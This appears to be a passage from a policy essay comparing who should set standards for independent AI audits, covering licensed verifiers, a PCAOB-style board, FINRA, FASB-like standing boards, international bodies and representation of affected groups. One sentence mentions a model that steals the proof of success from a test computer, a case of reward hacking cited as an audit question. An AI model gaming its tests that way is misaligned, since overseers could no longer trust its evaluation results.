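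The federal FRONTIER Act would create a licensed market of this kind. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which goes further than checking whether the developer followed it. But unless the Commerce Department defines "acceptable", a private firm would decide how much risk the public should bear.

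AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes an old precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection organisations that now certify cars and medical devices. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous. Insurers could learn about AI fraud in the same way, but not about a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

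### The PCAOB and its record

After Enron, Congress took the job of setting auditing standards for listed companies away from the profession and gave it to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board's five members, of whom exactly two must be or have been certified public accountants. The board is funded mainly by a compulsory fee on listed companies, so auditors can't threaten its budget.

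To change a standard, the PCAOB publishes a proposal, takes public comments and votes on a final text. The SEC then invites comments again, and the standard takes effect only if the SEC approves it. This process took about 17 months for a recent standard on auditors' general responsibilities. The board proposed it in March 2023 and adopted it in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that August. The standard applied to financial years beginning from mid-December 2024 and replaced temporary rules that the board had borrowed from the profession in 2003.

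The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. In its 2023 inspections, it found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support some part of its opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The rate was 34% in 2021 and 39% in 2024. The board picks many audits because it expects problems, so these rates overstate the failure rate across the profession, but they are still high for an industry that has had an inspector for twenty years.

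A high failure rate could mean that inspections don't work or that they are good at finding faults. A comparison by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux helps separate these explanations. Some foreign governments let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, and others refused. Auditors subject to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The countries differ in other ways, but this is reasonable evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful.

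Former and current PCAOB employees also helped staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The KPMG staff improved the paperwork for those audits in advance, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Staff at an AI board that held secret test networks would face the same temptation to leak, since they could often earn more at the companies whose models they tested.

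An AI version of the PCAOB would need many more specialists than now exist. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* reports that Miles Brundage used the size of the PCAOB's staff to show how under-resourced AI assurance is. Such a body would also need political protection. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its duties to the SEC, though the measure didn't become law.

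Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a different model from finance: a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. FINRA is funded by its members, which are the firms it regulates. This brings in expertise quickly, and the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can do much by threatening to leave. If a body's members were the five frontier developers, each could have a great deal of influence over it.

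### Standing boards for audit standards

The standing board that Manheim and colleagues propose would mainly issue guidance. They argue that one-off standards do harm because inconsistent and outdated rules pile up and nobody has the job of withdrawing the old ones. They base the board on the FASB, which issues guidance whenever a new kind of transaction raises a question the rules don't answer. If an auditor asked whether a model that steals the proof of success from the test computer has passed or failed, the board could answer within weeks, and every other auditor could apply the same answer.

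The proposal would separate setting audit criteria from deciding what companies must do. A financial audit can succeed even if it shows that a company has more debts than assets, because the auditor's job is to establish the facts. Similarly, an AI audit would report whether a company tested for a danger and what it found, and lawmakers would decide whether to require the test or forbid the result. This division is sensible, but it limits the board that sets the criteria. If lawmakers never act, the public will get accurate reports, but nobody will have the power to stop the models they describe.

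Manheim and colleagues want the board to consist of people who build and carry out audits, in cooperation with companies and regulators. These people would know what works in practice, but they would also profit from rules that require more audits. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board wouldn't by itself prevent companies from capturing the process, though open meetings and drafts would make capture easier to see. Requiring a public body to approve the board's standards, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, would add a stronger check.

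### An international body

A model released in California is available in Kenya the same day, and a stolen copy can run anywhere. If every country writes its own test, a developer may have to pass many slightly different ones, while a country with no testers has to trust someone else's test. Manheim and colleagues cite the regulation of medicines, where inconsistent national rules duplicate work and do the most harm in poorer countries.

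Sen. Jerry McNerney has urged countries and leading AI companies to create standards committees, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Neither his appeal nor the joint statement that nearly 30 countries backed gives anyone authority to set a pass mark. The International Network's advice on running tests shows that governments can agree on methods, but agreeing on how much risk to accept is harder. Governments that regard AI as a military advantage will be reluctant to let other countries decide when a model is too dangerous.

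Aviation uses a less ambitious arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards, national authorities apply them, and a country that departs from a standard must notify the other countries. For AI, an international body could maintain a common network test and accredit laboratories to run it. Countries could then use the same test result even if one set its limit at 5% and another at 2%.

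### Who speaks for people at risk

Hospital patients don't sit on standards committees, and most don't know such committees exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The center's companion overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

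The companies' choices already affect which harms get attention. Industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's account of the Center's work, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Even a perfect test for cyberattacks would not help a person who loses a job because an AI system assessed her incorrectly.

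The Center's cautionary example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that the audits look for one kind of bias, a difference in selection rates by race and gender. An employer could therefore meet the requirement with a tool that rejects nearly every disabled applicant. The researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit report. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the other 373 may not have broken it. When a law requires an assessment, companies can easily do only the minimum that satisfies it, particularly if the people harmed by the tool had no say in what auditors must measure.

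Giving an affected group one seat on a board of twelve wouldn't change much if the other eleven members have technical staff and the group has none. A representative of hospital workers, for example, would need a budget for an independent analyst and the right to a written answer. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US agency NTIA, recommends that auditors' training include how to gather and use the views of affected communities. This would help auditors notice harms that the criteria leave out.

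Even if the public is well represented in setting the criteria, it can't rely on criteria alone. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the Center's guide, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A hospital gains little from learning that a model failed its audit if the company can release the model anyway.

### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legitimacy | Reach across borders | Best use |
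|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Very high | Very low | High | Low | High, because they sell worldwide | Helping to draft tests |
| Evaluators as a profession | High, but few people | Medium | High | Low to medium | Medium | Drafting and revising tests |
| Formal standards bodies | Medium | Medium, as companies can afford more delegates | Low | Medium | High | Definitions and reporting rules |
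| Government regulator or institute | Depends on pay | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Varies | High in a democracy | Low | Acceptable risk, approval |
| Licensed private verifiers | High | Low if developers choose them | High | Low | Medium | Running tests and finding new ones |
| PCAOB-style board | Medium to high | High | Low to medium | High, if a public body oversees it | Low to medium | Accrediting and inspecting auditors |
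| Standing standards board | High | Depends on its members and funding | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Turning goals into tests and revising them |
| International body | Medium | Medium | Very low | Medium | Very high | Shared tests and recognition of results |

These ratings are judgments, and several would change if a candidate had a different budget or different members. No candidate rates well in every column. The candidates with the most expertise mostly have the least claim to decide for other people, which is a good reason to let a public authority choose how much risk is acceptable and a more specialised board design the test.

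Splitting the work can also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. If a model passes and then causes a disaster, the legislature can blame the board's test, the board can blame the auditor, and the auditor can say it followed the rules. Each body should therefore sign and date its own decision, so that an investigator can find out whether the limit was too high, the test was poor, or somebody ran it badly.

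### What the disagreement turns on

Supporters of private verifiers and of regulators often disagree about whether acceptable risk is a technical question. Suppose experts estimate that lowering the limit from 5% to 1% would prevent about 20 hospital break-ins a year and delay each new model by two months. Better research could improve these estimates, but it couldn't show whether preventing the break-ins is worth the delay, because that depends on how much people value safe hospitals compared with earlier access to useful models.

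The two kinds of question overlap, however. In the earlier dispute over the network test, the standards body chose to measure fifty attempts at one hospital instead of one attempt at each of fifty. This detail of test design also favoured hospitals that criminals single out over hospitals they pick at random. Scholl makes a similar point about Freedman's hope of protecting facts from politics, noting that the evidence for vaccines hasn't kept them out of politics. A board that designs tests should list choices like the standards body's in its draft, so that the public authority has to make them openly.

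The measurements may also be too weak to support the limit a legislature wants. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. If a law capped the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, nobody could currently show whether a company had complied. Public authorities can still set limits for things auditors can measure and require caution for the rest.

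People also disagree about whether competition between verifiers would raise standards. The evidence from credit ratings and Gujarat suggests that competition lowers standards if companies pick their own examiners. Nobody has tested this with AI verifiers, and California's first ones won't be approved until about 2028. A government could find out sooner by running a small trial. It would assign half of the developers' models to verifiers at random, let developers choose verifiers for the rest, and have a second team re-check both groups.

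Barriers to entry complicate the argument about competition. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a start-up can't, and the Center for Democracy and Technology also warns about "regulatory moats". A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a $10 billion company's revenue and 10% of a $50 million company's. Revenue thresholds like those in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act solve most of this problem, but they would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Amuse on X worries that if only a few verifiers qualify, developers will wait months for an appointment. Strict accreditation could cause such delays, so a government that wants high standards may have to pay to train more auditors.

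Finally, a public board wouldn't have to change the acceptable chance of a break-in whenever a company releases a model. It could keep that limit for years and replace the test networks, tools and prompts every month. This would address a common doubt about whether public bodies can keep up with AI. The PCAOB took 17 months to get one standard from proposal to approval, and a frontier model can be out of date sooner than that.

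The board could have the power to issue a temporary rule at once in an emergency. If a new attack method appeared on Monday, the board could require audits to cover it from Friday and publish its reasons the same day. The rule would expire after six months unless it had gone through public comment and the public authority had approved it.
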